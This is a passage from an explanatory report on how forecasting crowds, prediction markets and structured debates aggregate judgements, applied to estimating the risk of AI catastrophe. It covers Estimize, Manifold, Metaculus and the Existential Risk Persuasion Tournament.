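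Estimize was convinced anyway, and in November 2015 it began hiding other users' forecasts until each user had made their own. Its average had beaten the Wall Street consensus 57% of the time before the experiment, and it did so 64% of the time for the same stocks in the year after the switch. These figures come from different years, so other changes to the site or its users could explain part of the improvement, although *Following the crowd* (Roddel 2019), a summary from Da's university, presents them as the difference between users who could and couldn't see other forecasts. For stocks with more than 30 forecasts, the rate rose only from 62% to 67%, which could more easily be chance.

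### Why individuals improved and the average got worse

The two accuracy results are compatible because averaging cancels errors only when some estimates are too high and others too low. Suppose a company will earn 50 cents a share, and the few early forecasts on the site average 54. Four more people arrive with private estimates of 42, 46, 52 and 60. Their estimates are off by six cents on average, but the average of the four is exactly 50.

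Now suppose all four see the early average and move halfway towards it, answering 48, 50, 53 and 57. Three of the four have improved, and they are off by three cents on average, half as much as before. But the average of their answers is now 52, which is two cents too high. Their private errors still cancel out when averaged, but every answer also includes half of the early forecasters' four-cent error, which does not.

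The same thing seems to have happened on Estimize. When more of the late forecasters had viewed the page, the late average was more likely to be wrong in the same direction as the early one. Da and Huang also split each average's squared error into individual error and diversity, as in Page's theorem. In the pilot, the blind forecasts were more diverse for all 12 stocks where diversity was not tied, but their individual errors were larger for ten of those stocks.

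The average in the example gets worse because the early forecasts were wrong. If they had averaged 50, moving towards them would have made everyone more accurate without changing the average. An organiser who shows early answers is relying on them being about as accurate as the average of later answers.

### The users everyone looked at

Da and Huang measured each Estimize user's influence with PageRank, a method Google developed to rank web pages. A user scored highly if many others viewed their forecasts, especially if those viewers were influential themselves. The researchers also tried three simpler measures, such as how many forecasts a user had made, and got similar results.

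When the page included forecasts from many influential users, people who viewed it gave even less weight to their own information. If influential users forecast above or below the current average early on, the average later moved in the same direction. Some of this movement may have happened because everyone was reacting to the same news, but that is a weaker explanation for why people who had opened the page followed the crowd more closely when influential users were on it.

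Da and Huang contradict themselves on whether influential users were more accurate. Their introduction says they were not, and they found no relationship between a user's PageRank and average accuracy. A later section says influential users made more accurate forecasts on average. The PageRank result supports the introduction, so users apparently did not choose whom to look at mainly by accuracy, even though the site published results every quarter.

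The effect on the group depended on whether the influential users were right. Da and Huang used the stock price on the day of the forecast as a rough check on this. When the price was falling, the final average became more accurate if influential users lowered their forecasts and less accurate if they raised them. When the price was rising, neither change had a clear effect.

### Yes-or-no questions answered in turn

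Estimize users gave numbers, so their private information could still affect the average even when they followed the crowd. Frey and van de Rijt (2021), in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, tested choices between two answers, which are closer to the original cascade model. In their laboratory experiment, students answered questions on subjects such as geometry, art and history, and only some could see how many earlier students had chosen each answer.

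Frey and van de Rijt report the number of correct majorities in each of eight sessions for 25 questions that most people got right on their own. In total, the majority was correct 179 times out of 200 when people answered independently and 160 times out of 200 when they saw the earlier choices. Individual answers, however, were more accurate when people saw the earlier choices, as on Estimize.

A second experiment, run online, included groups of 100. On easy questions, a crowd that started badly eventually recovered, which would not happen in the simple cascade model. People evidently used what they knew when they knew it well. On difficult questions, wrong majorities showed no tendency to correct themselves.

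Their mathematical model helps explain the difference. If 51% of people would get a question right alone, and earlier answers have a fairly strong influence, the crowd can settle with 93% of people right or with only 8% right. Either majority sustains itself once formed, and the first few answers largely determine which one forms.

But social influence can also help a crowd when most people would have been wrong on their own. On questions of this kind, the share of 100-person groups with a correct majority rose from 9% to 30% when members saw earlier choices, because a lucky run of correct early answers could sometimes lead later members to answer correctly too. Frey and van de Rijt had few such questions, however, and saw no such benefit in the 15-person online groups.

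### What forecasting platforms hide

Since 2015, Estimize has required each user to make a first forecast before seeing the others. Metaculus, a public platform that asks for probabilities on many subjects including AI, has a weaker rule. According to its *FAQ*, Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast for a while after a question opens, because the first predictions might bias later ones. It used to hide the crowd's forecast until ten users had predicted.

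Judging by the cascade model, even a short delay before people see each other's answers is worthwhile. If the first eleven people answer without seeing each other's choices, and each has a two-in-three chance of being right, their majority is wrong 12% of the time, compared with 29% for a crowd that sees earlier answers from the start.

But once the hidden period ends, newcomers can see the crowd's forecast before answering unless they have chosen to hide it in their settings. The crowd on a question that has been open for three years may therefore include many people who never gave an independent answer. Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts, and by default it withdraws a forecast that its author hasn't updated or reaffirmed within a tenth of the question's lifetime. These rules keep old forecasts from dominating, but they don't separate recent forecasts that contain new information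 from those that repeat the displayed median.

Metaculus's scoring system doesn't fully solve this problem. One score compares users with an impartial baseline, and another compares them with each other. Someone who copies a good crowd forecast can do well on the first without adding anything to the crowd's knowledge. Estimize's rule is better for an organiser who wants to know how many separate judgements went into a number, because it leaves a record of everyone's first answer.

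### Questions without an earnings report

An AI panel could easily adopt Estimize's rule, and the experiment suggests that this would help a little even though many experts already know the famous public estimates. The blind users on Estimize could likewise all see the Wall Street consensus, yet hiding the site's own forecasts seems to have improved the average more often than not.

The improvement from hiding other people's answers might be small compared with the error that remains. Estimize users forecasting Goldman Sachs's earnings missed the true figure by about $1.67, and hiding other forecasters' numbers reduced the error by 1.3 cents. Hiding answers also would not remove the errors that AI experts already share.

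Prominent people are a bigger concern. On Estimize, a widely followed user who made a bad forecast would have the result shown beside their name within months, yet influence does not seem to have depended on accuracy. A well-known AI researcher can publish a 30% estimate of catastrophe before the panel meets and defend it for decades without any such test. Da and Huang could also use stock prices as a hint about whether influential users were moving the crowd in the right direction. There is no good equivalent for AI catastrophe, since AI companies' share prices reflect expected profits and contain very little information about the risk of extinction.

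Shorter-run AI questions do resolve, so they could help members decide whom to follow, but they may be unusually hard. *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* analyzes the platform's record using the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome. A perfect score is 0, and forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25. The Metaculus crowd scored 0.127 across all the questions studied and 0.210 on those about AI. The gap may simply reflect harder questions, and the analysis doesn't show whether copying contributed to it. The lower accuracy still gives members of an AI panel less reason to defer to a crowd than they would have on most subjects.

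Da and Huang's results also suggest a way to measure prominent members' influence within a panel. The organiser could collect everyone's first estimates blind, then randomly show some members the panel's answers with names and others the same answers without names. If the members who saw names moved further towards the famous people's numbers, the difference between the groups would show how much of the change came from the names. Comparing both groups' new estimates with their first ones would show how far the numbers themselves had moved people.

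## Prediction markets, where the shared judgement is a price

Estimize could improve its average a little by hiding other people's forecasts, but a prediction market can't hide its price because traders need it to decide whether to buy or sell. Supporters of markets consider this visibility a strength because anyone who thinks the price is wrong can make money by correcting it. That argument has some force when a question resolves soon and enough people are paying attention, but it is much weaker for AI catastrophe.

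### How bets become a probability

On Manifold, a website where users create markets on almost any question, traders buy from an automated program. The program holds a stock of "yes" shares, which each pay $1 if the event happens, and "no" shares, which each pay $1 if it doesn't. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, explain the basic pricing rule. If the program holds y yes shares and n no shares, the price of a yes share is

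n / (n + y),

and y × n must be the same after each trade as before it.

Suppose the program holds 1,000 shares of each kind, so the price is 50 cents. A trader who thinks the event is likely pays $100 for yes shares. The program creates 100 new shares of each kind, adds them to its stock, and hands over yes shares until the number of yes shares it holds times the number of no shares is back to one million. The trader gets 191 shares at an average price of 52 cents, and the price rises to about 55 cents. Each purchase makes the next yes share more expensive, so the trader eventually stops buying.

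When traders deal directly with each other, a standard economic model shows whose opinions count most. It assumes that people value money logarithmically, so that halving their wealth hurts as much as doubling it pleases. A trader with wealth w who puts the probability at π, and is too small to move the price p alone, will then hold

w × (π − p) / (p × (1 − p))

yes shares. A negative result means betting against the event. Every bet needs someone on the other side, so the holdings add up to zero, which happens when the price equals the average of everyone's probabilities weighted by their wealth. If one trader with $1,000 says 2% and nine traders with $100 each say 12%, the price settles at 6.7%, while their plain average is 11%.

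This weighting is useful if wealth reflects skill. Traders who are often right grow richer and gain influence over later prices, so nobody has to decide who the experts are. But this only works on questions that resolve. On a question that will stay open for decades, a trader's influence depends on the money they brought or won on other subjects, such as basketball.

### The reward for disagreeing

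When a survey panellist copies the displayed median, the organiser counts that answer like any other. In a market, someone who agrees with the price has no reason to trade, because people make money only by disagreeing with the price and being right. An information cascade should therefore be harder to sustain in a market than in a survey.

However, traders have to trust their own judgement enough to bet on it. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% and sees a price of 14% may reasonably wonder what the other traders know. Rasooly and Rozzi represent this by moving each trader's belief a fraction λ of the way towards the price. With λ = 0.5, the trader's disagreement with the price is half as large, and so is the bet, by the formula above. With λ = 1, traders adopt the price as their belief, so nobody corrects it. Herding in a market can therefore mean that people don't trade, so their private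 information never reaches the price.

Traders can correct a mistaken price only if some of them know something it doesn't yet reflect, the reward is worth their effort, and the question resolves soon enough to justify tying up their money. The reward doesn't always have to be cash. Graefe and Armstrong cite one study in which play-money markets on sport were as accurate as real-money ones, but another in which real-money markets made better forecasts on other subjects.

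### Moving prices at random

Rasooly and Rozzi tested whether traders correct wrong prices. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 Manifold markets to three groups. They bought YES shares in the first group until each price rose by five percentage points, bought NO shares in the second until each price fell by five points, and left the third alone. Because they chose the direction at random, their trades carried no information about the events.

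Many of the questions were about AI, and others were about elections, wars or sport. The average market had 27 traders. The researchers left out any market where moving the price would have cost more than 200 mana, Manifold's play money. Users could convert 200 mana into a $2 donation to charity.

| Time after the trades | Gap between the raised and lowered prices (percentage points) | Share of the gap that had closed |
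|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10.0 | 0% |
| One week | 7.5 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 44% |

Traders corrected part of the error, mostly in the first week, but more than half of it remained after two months. Prices recovered much faster in an earlier experiment that Rasooly and Rozzi describe. The economist Colin Camerer placed random bets on horses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, and the effect on the odds seemed to disappear within about 20 minutes. People betting on a horse race get paid that afternoon, and they may already agree roughly on what the odds should be.

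Prices also corrected more in busier Manifold markets. In markets with any trading in the previous 24 hours, 51% of the gap closed within a week, compared with 19% in the others. The gap closed by 33% in markets with more traders than the median and by 17% in those with fewer. It closed by 47% in markets whose questions also appeared on Metaculus and by 23% in the rest, perhaps because traders could consult an estimate other than the price. The evidence for the last two differences is only suggestive, and the researchers didn't assign these features at random.

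The false prices may have lasted without persuading anyone. Rasooly and Rozzi also simulated a market of eleven traders who learned nothing from the price, and the price still moved only about 40% of the way back. The simulated traders had limited money and were cautious with it, so they didn't bet enough to undo the original purchase. On the real website, many users probably never looked at the market again. The experiment can't separate these causes from herding, but the price misleads anyone who reads it, whatever the cause.

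Between December 2024 and February 2025, Rasooly and Rozzi ran a follow-up in 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars. They moved prices by four points, at an average cost of $15.72 per trade. Prices again recovered only partly. In markets with recent trading, 43% of the gap closed, compared with 51% in the play-money version, but the follow-up was too small to show which kind of market recovers better.

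Rasooly and Rozzi left questions that would resolve after 2025 out of their main experiment because very long-run markets are less typical of other platforms. They acknowledge that such markets may be relatively easy to manipulate, so their results may understate how easily someone could manipulate a market on AI catastrophe by 2100.

### Markets against polls

A market could correct its errors slowly and still be more accurate than a survey. Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, compared the two in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to a market, which ranked traders by earnings, or to a "prediction poll", which ranked people by the accuracy of the probabilities they stated. Some poll members worked alone and others in teams. The comparison covered 261 events over two seasons. It excluded superforecasters,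 according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the poll forecasts. But team polls did better than the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long questions. In the last few weeks before a question resolved, the two methods were about equally accurate.

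This timing fits the argument about incentives, since a trader who corrects an error a week before resolution is soon paid for it. The questions in this tournament typically lasted less than three months. A question about AI catastrophe by 2100 will spend decades at the stage where markets did worst, which is longer than most of its traders will live.

Team members, unlike traders, could explain their reasoning to each other, so the comparison wasn't only between prices and stated probabilities. In another part of the tournament, the researchers asked traders to state a probability before each order. After similar weighting, these probabilities were at least as accurate as the prices.

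An organiser should be careful about borrowing the statistical adjustments for a panel on AI risk. Recalibration often means pushing the average away from 50%, because people who each know only part of the evidence tend to be too cautious as a group. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, give the formula

adjusted probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

and used a = 1.5 for ordinary forecasters in teams. This turns 70% into 78%, which is fairly harmless, but it turns 5% into 1.2%. The researchers could choose a by checking earlier forecasts against outcomes. Nobody can do that for AI catastrophe, and the adjustment would cut the panel's estimate by three quarters.

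The 2024 study compared markets and team polls on 136 questions from the tournament's fourth season. It used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), on which someone who always says 50% scores 0.5.

| Forecasters | Market | Team poll |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.215 | 0.203 |
| Superforecasters | 0.173 | 0.156 |

The polls' lead was not statistically significant. Choosing better forecasters mattered about three times as much as choosing between a market and a poll, even though the groups of superforecasters were less than a third the size of the others. A plain average of the superforecasters' answers was more accurate than a carefully weighted average of everyone else's. (Many superforecasters chose their own format, so the comparison between their market and their poll is less reliable than the one between ordinary forecasters.)

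Markets may have done better here than in the 2017 study because traders traded with an automated program instead of each other. In a randomised comparison with more than 1,300 forecasters, markets with such a program were more accurate, especially on questions that few people traded. This matters for AI catastrophe because most markets on it have very few traders.

Graefe and Armstrong's laboratory experiment is the only one of these studies that also included classic Delphi and meetings. Delphi groups were off by 5.6 percentage points on average, nominal groups by 5.9, markets by 7.1 and ordinary meetings by 7.2. These overall differences could be due to chance. But markets were significantly less accurate than meetings on three of the ten questions and significantly more accurate on none. Before the experiment, eight specialists, most of them experienced with prediction markets, on average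 expected markets to come second to Delphi.

Each question included an older figure, such as the 4.1% of Americans who were 65 or over in 1900, and asked for a more recent one. The older figure was also the market's starting price, so traders had to spend play money to move away from it. Everyone else saw it too but could write down another number. Traders also rated their task the most difficult of the four, and some of their errors may have come from trouble with trading rather than a lack of knowledge. An AI researcher who has never used a prediction market could easily have the same problem.

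Students recalling facts had little private information to reveal, so the experiment didn't test markets in the conditions where supporters expect them to do best. But the larger tournament involved real events and motivated forecasters, and a well-run poll again did at least as well as the market.

### A bet nobody can collect

Nobody can collect on a correct bet that humanity will go extinct, so "yes" shares are worthless to a trader who holds them until the question resolves. A "no" share pays out in every future where the trader is alive. For someone who plans to hold it to the end, it is therefore a bond, worth the same whether the risk of extinction is 0.1% or 50%.

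Long horizons distort prices even for disasters that leave survivors. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening by a date 24 years away. At 4% interest, a dollar paid then is worth 39 cents today, so a no share is worth 98% of that, or 38 cents, and a yes share is worth 0.8 cents. If the platform pays no interest, a trader who knows the true probability and intends to hold the shares will buy no shares only below 38 cents, when the yes price is above 62 cents, and yes shares only below 0.8 cents. Any yes price between 0.8 and 62 cents can therefore persist, even if all the traders know it is wrong.

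For extinction, the lower limit on the price also disappears, because a yes share is worthless to someone who plans to keep it. If the question runs until 2100, a no share is worth about five cents today, so the yes price could be above 90% before buying no became a good investment.

A platform can fix part of this by paying interest on the money traders have tied up. Traders can also sell their shares early, so someone who expects public fear of AI to grow might buy "yes" shares now and sell them at a higher price next year. But that is a bet on what other traders will later pay, which gives people a reason to follow the crowd.

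Lowering a price that is too high also costs much more than raising it. In a market that uses the pricing rule described above, with a product of one million and a "yes" price of 2 cents, someone can raise the price to 7 cents by spending $131. To bring it back down to 2 cents, another trader would have to spend $3,355 on "no" shares. If humanity survives, that trader will make a profit of $131 in 2100, a total return of 3.9% over more than seventy years. Few people would take that offer, even if they were sure that 7% was too high.

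Users of these markets know about the problem. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* says that extinction markets on Manifold "trade more like opinion polls". A comment on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets*, which lists several of these markets, uses the phrase "mana-weighted polls". If that is right, traders no longer have a financial incentive to correct the price, but they still see the crowd's estimate before giving their own.

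### Prices in 2025 and 2026

The available prices on AI catastrophe come mostly from play-money markets, many of them tiny. In June 2026 Manifold had a fairly large one on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2100. Two much smaller markets concern disasters that most people would survive: Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* and Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?*

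Metaculus, which collects forecasts without trading, is a useful comparison. Its questions include lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (2024) and one by jzima (2017) about extinction from any cause.

| Event | Probability | Participation | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wipes out humanity before 2100 (Manifold) | 14% | 814 traders, 4.2 million mana traded | June 2026 |
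| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100 (lbiii, Metaculus) | 2% | 76 forecasters | October 2025 |
| Human extinction by 2100 from any cause (jzima, Metaculus) | 1% | Not known | November 2025 |
| AI kills more than 5% of humans within three months, before 2030 (Manifold) | 5% | 7 traders, 605 mana traded | March 2025 |
| Rogue AI kills at least a million people by 2100 (Manifold) | 78% | 8 traders, 338 mana traded | February 2026 |

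Manifold's 14% is seven times Metaculus's 2%, even though the Metaculus question is slightly broader because it also counts a disaster with a few thousand survivors. Some of the difference may come from the eight months between the two figures. In an ordinary market, a gap this large would attract traders seeking a profit. Here nobody can expect to collect much by closing it, so the two numbers can stay far apart indefinitely.

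The gap may also be partly due to who takes part. Rasooly and Rozzi cite an informal survey in which most Manifold users said they were aligned with or interested in the "rationalist" movement, an online community that has discussed the dangers of AI for many years. The market's 814 traders therefore probably represent far fewer than 814 independent opinions.

Manifold's prices are generally well calibrated. For example, events priced at around 40% have happened about 40% of the time. But this record comes from questions that resolved, so it provides little evidence about a market whose traders cannot be paid for being right.

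### Loans, substitutes and later judges

One proposed fix is to pay the pessimist first. Someone who fears extinction borrows $100 today and repays an agreed amount in ten years if the world survives. At 4% interest, the repayment on an ordinary loan would be $148. A borrower who thinks there is a 20% chance of extinction should be willing to promise up to $185, because they expect only an 80% chance of having to pay it. The terms people accept are therefore some evidence of what they believe.

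Unfortunately, an ordinary bank loan also goes unpaid if everyone dies, so a pessimist with good credit could borrow $100 from a bank and promise to repay $148. People who would accept worse terms are often those whom banks consider unlikely to repay, and a lender will charge them extra for that reason alone. Small risks also barely affect the terms. Over 24 years, a 2% chance of extinction would justify paying 4.09% interest instead of 4%.

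Another approach is to bet on questions about AI that resolve sooner, and people do put real money on these. On 10 October 2026, traders on the platform Polymarket put a 40% chance on the AI company Anthropic pausing its training by the end of the month (24/7 Wall St., *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month*, 2026). But it isn't clear what such a price implies about catastrophe. A pause might mean the company had discovered something alarming, which should raise estimates of the risk, or had become more careful, which should lower them.

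Markets on smaller disasters are a more direct substitute. Scrooge McDuck suggests using them because the sizes of plagues, wars and financial crises tend to follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size makes an event rarer by about the same factor. Suppose market prices implied a 10% chance that AI kills a million people and a 3% chance that it kills ten million. Extending the pattern to eight billion deaths would give a chance of about 0.09%.

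That calculation assumes that extinction is just a larger version of a smaller accident. Many people who worry about AI think a very capable system would either be stopped early or kill everyone, with little in between. One commenter on Manifold's market about the death of 5% of humans argues that in most cases where this happened, everybody would die. If so, the price of the smaller disaster could stay low even when the risk of extinction was high.

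An organiser who uses a smaller disaster as a substitute for extinction must also estimate how likely extinction is if that disaster happens. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* reports a Metaculus estimate of 50% that an extreme AI disaster would wipe out most of humanity. Multiplying this estimate by the price of a disaster market is less rigorous than it looks, because the estimate will be just as hard to check as the answer to the original question.

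Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* shows how badly thin markets can handle links between events. Traders estimate the probability that AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, given various earlier events. In May 2026 the probability was 13% if revenue from deep learning doubled every two years until 2030, and 5% if it didn't. One of those must happen, so the overall probability should be between 5% and 13%. But the probability was 45% if developers shut down an AI system for seeking power before 2050 and 13% if they didn't, which puts the overall probability between 13% and 45%. The two ranges overlap only at 13%. The market had two traders and a total volume of 230 mana, so there was hardly anyone to notice the inconsistency and little to gain by fixing it.

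A market can also be settled by what people believe later. Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe* is meant to be settled by a poll in 2100, which would ask philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and superintelligences what probability people should have assigned in 2023 to an AI catastrophe before 2075. In September 2025 the price was 38%, with 17 traders. The poll can only take place if somebody is left to answer it, and one user asked what would happen to the market if its creator was dead by then. People who know that humanity survived may also underestimate how dangerous the situation was.

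Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a more careful design that doesn't require waiting until 2100. Forecasters report probabilities one after another, and after each report the market closes with some fixed chance. The organiser then pays all but a few of them according to how well they matched the final forecast. That forecast is meant to stand in for the truth because the last forecaster has seen more information than the earlier ones. Because the closing time is random, nobody knows whose forecast will determine the payments.

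If a forecaster reports p and the final forecaster reports r, the score is

r × ln(p) + (1 − r) × ln(1 − p),

and a score closer to zero earns more. Suppose you believe the risk is 10%. You think the final forecaster will probably see reassuring evidence and say 5%, but has a one-in-five chance of seeing alarming evidence and saying 30%. The average of those possible answers is 10%, so reporting 10% gives you the best expected score, −0.325. Reporting the likelier answer of 5% would give −0.346. In general, if you trust the later forecaster to use the evidence well, their expected answer is the same as your present belief, and honesty pays.

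Without that trust, the incentive reverses. Suppose you still believe the risk is 10% but expect the final forecaster to repeat a respectable consensus of 2% whatever the evidence. You would score −0.149 for answering 10% and −0.098 for answering 2%, so the payment would reward you for hiding what you know. An organiser would see forecasters agree without knowing that the scoring rule had caused it. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had a similar problem when it scored people on predicting another group's answers.

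*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) warns against a cruder version, in which organisers run a normal market and settle it at its own final price. The review describes such a market as a bubble because a share is worth only what other traders will pay for it. This approach appeared to succeed in a project on whether scientific findings would replicate. The organisers settled the market at its final prices because the replications were taking too long, and it correctly predicted 75% of the outcomes. But the review points out that the traders had thought they were betting on the replications themselves, so the result can't show how people would behave if they knew they would be paid for agreeing with each other.

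## Open debate in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In an open debate, unlike a market, people hear the reasons behind each other's estimates. The largest test of open debate on AI risk was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity and trying to change each other's minds. Karger and colleagues found that neither group persuaded the other much, a surprising result given most research on group discussion.

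### What discussion does to groups

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Everyone else in the room was an actor, and on some turns all the actors gave the same wrong answer. The real participants went along with them about a third of the time, but far less often when even one actor gave the right answer. An AI sceptic might therefore keep quiet if all the other researchers in a group were worried, but probably not if a few of them were sceptical too.

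Groups also tend to talk about what everyone already knows. In a 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus, groups of four students chose between three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information about the candidates, most groups picked the best one. In other groups, the experimenters told each member only some of the best candidate's strengths. Together, the members still had all the information, but fewer than a quarter of these groups picked the best candidate.

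Part of the reason is that when more people know a fact, more people can mention it. If each member of a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. Suppose four AI experts share two reasons to expect a catastrophe, and each also knows a different reason not to. Together they have four reassuring facts and two alarming ones, but they will probably discuss more of the alarming ones.

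Discussion among like-minded people can also make them more extreme. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss subjects such as climate change in groups with others from their own city. Most of the Boulder groups became more liberal, most of the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative, and views within each group became more alike. Participants gave their final opinions anonymously, so they weren't simply trying to please the people in the room.

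Other research is much more encouraging. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked a crowd of more than 5,000 people in Buenos Aires general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone and then discussed some of the questions in groups of five. The average of just four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of the whole crowd's first answers. When a crowd is that large, the error left in its average is mostly error that people share, so discussion must have reduced some of that shared error. The groups also stayed separate, so a persuasive person with a wrong answer could mislead only four others.

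The Good Judgment Project competed in the geopolitical forecasting tournaments that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015. It randomly assigned some of its volunteers to teams and had others work alone, and the teams forecast more accurately. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists teamwork among the methods that beat an unweighted average of the crowd's forecasts in those tournaments. But team members could learn whom to listen to because most of the questions resolved within months, whereas forecasters can't learn this from questions about human extinction.

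### The four stages

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute wanted independent estimates as well as a debate, so it gradually showed participants each other's views.

| Stage | Who worked together | What a member could see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | No other participant's forecasts |
| 2 | Teams from one camp, either superforecasters or experts | Teammates' forecasts and reasons |
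| 3 | Mixed teams of superforecasters and experts | Forecasts and reasons from both camps |
| 4 | The same mixed teams | Another team's written case as well |

The organisers therefore have a first estimate from everyone, which most markets and some real-time surveys lack. Anchoring may still have had some effect on that estimate. *Deep Analysis*, an AI-written comparison of two versions of the tournament paper, mentions outside reviewers who asked whether displaying "prior forecasts" could have anchored people's answers. From the second stage on, participants were not necessarily anonymous.

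The order of the stages also matters. Participants spent the first team stage with their own camp, as the residents of Boulder and Colorado Springs did, and met the other camp only later. By then some were tired of the tournament. Damien Laird, a participant, wrote afterwards that teams posted fewer comments over the months.

Sources disagree about the size of each camp, but the tournament appears to have had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives these numbers the other way round, as does Hadshar's summary of the AI forecasts, written with the institute. However, Hadshar's table includes AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, which would be impossible if there had been only 80. The breakdown of experts also adds up to 80: 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks, 9 in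 climate and 15 in long-run risks generally.

Only 111 people, 72 superforecasters and 39 experts, completed all four stages. The dropout rate was 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. Experts willing to spend four months on a forecasting tournament are probably unusual, and those who finish it even more so.

### How far apart the camps ended

Hadshar reports these medians for the superforecasters and the AI specialists. "Extinction" includes any outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, and "catastrophe" means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years.

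| AI causes | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |

The camps disagreed less, in relative terms, the further ahead they looked, which may be because much of their disagreement is about how soon the danger arrives. A survey after the tournament partly supports this. Among respondents, the median forecast for extinction by 2100 had been 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for AI experts, a ratio of about nine. When asked to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply had arrived by 2070, they gave medians of 1% and 6%, a ratio of six. For extinction by 2200 on the same assumption, the medians were 3% and 7%. Only about twenty AI experts answered, and the survey defined extinction less precisely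 than the tournament did, but the camps evidently disagreed about more than when such AI would arrive.

Many of the arguments in the teams' written summaries were about whether AI could kill everyone. People who gave low estimates pointed out that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to hunt them down. People who gave high estimates listed methods such as engineered diseases and attacks on supply chains, and argued that an AI might need to succeed only once.

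The camps agreed more about what to do. When the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among different risks to humanity, both camps gave AI the largest share. A superforecaster who puts the risk of extinction at 0.4% can still think the world spends too little on reducing it.

The published medians probably understate how much people moved. Hadshar's figures cover 88 superforecasters, but only 72 finished, so the figures must include people who left early and could not respond to the arguments they missed. The problem may be worse for the experts, about half of whom dropped out. Analyzing only the people who stayed would measure the effect of the debate better, though it would exclude anyone who quit out of frustration with the other side.

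### Paying people to predict each other

The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to see who was right. In *Improving judgments of existential risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had proposed scoring forecasters partly on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements, a method called reciprocal scoring. In the tournament, participants gave their own forecasts for the years after 2030 and also predicted the superforecasters' and experts' forecasts. They scored well if those predictions were close.

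The reasoning is that careful people in another group are also looking for the truth, so anyone who wants to predict their answer should look for it too. This works well if nobody knows what the other group thinks. Once everyone knows that AI experts worry more than superforecasters do, it is easier to predict the experts' answers by studying the experts than by studying AI.

Participants could record their own view separately from the prediction they were scored on, so a person who believed 10% did not have to hide it to earn a good score. But the score therefore gave people little direct reason to improve their own long-run estimates. The other rewards were prizes for good written arguments, which went to the writers whether or not anyone changed their mind.

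Participants who predicted others' forecasts more accurately, as measured by their reciprocal scores, tended to think the risks were lower. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of AI experts, it was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts, though that top fifth was only five people.

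Greater insight is only one possible explanation for why the forecasters with better scores were less worried. Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting superforecasters' answers. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' answers. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so they may have known their friends' opinions.

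Measuring errors in percentage points could also favour people with low estimates. Suppose the experts' median is 3%, and one person guesses it is 10% while another guesses 0.3%. The first is off by 7 percentage points and the second by only 2.7. In ratio terms, the first is much closer, because 10% is about three times too high and 0.3% is ten times too low. If people assume that others think roughly as they do, a score in percentage points would therefore penalise worried people more than unworried ones for the same assumption.

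### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned

Some critics thought the tournament's participants had too little time to consider AI, or that nobody had made the case for AI risk well. The institute followed up with a smaller project in April and May 2023. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call it an adversarial collaboration, meaning that people who disagree work together to find out why.

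The researchers chose 11 "sceptics", including nine superforecasters, who had all put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. They also chose 11 "concerned" participants, AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse that would keep humanity tiny or very poor for at least a million years. The sceptics read background material recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists.

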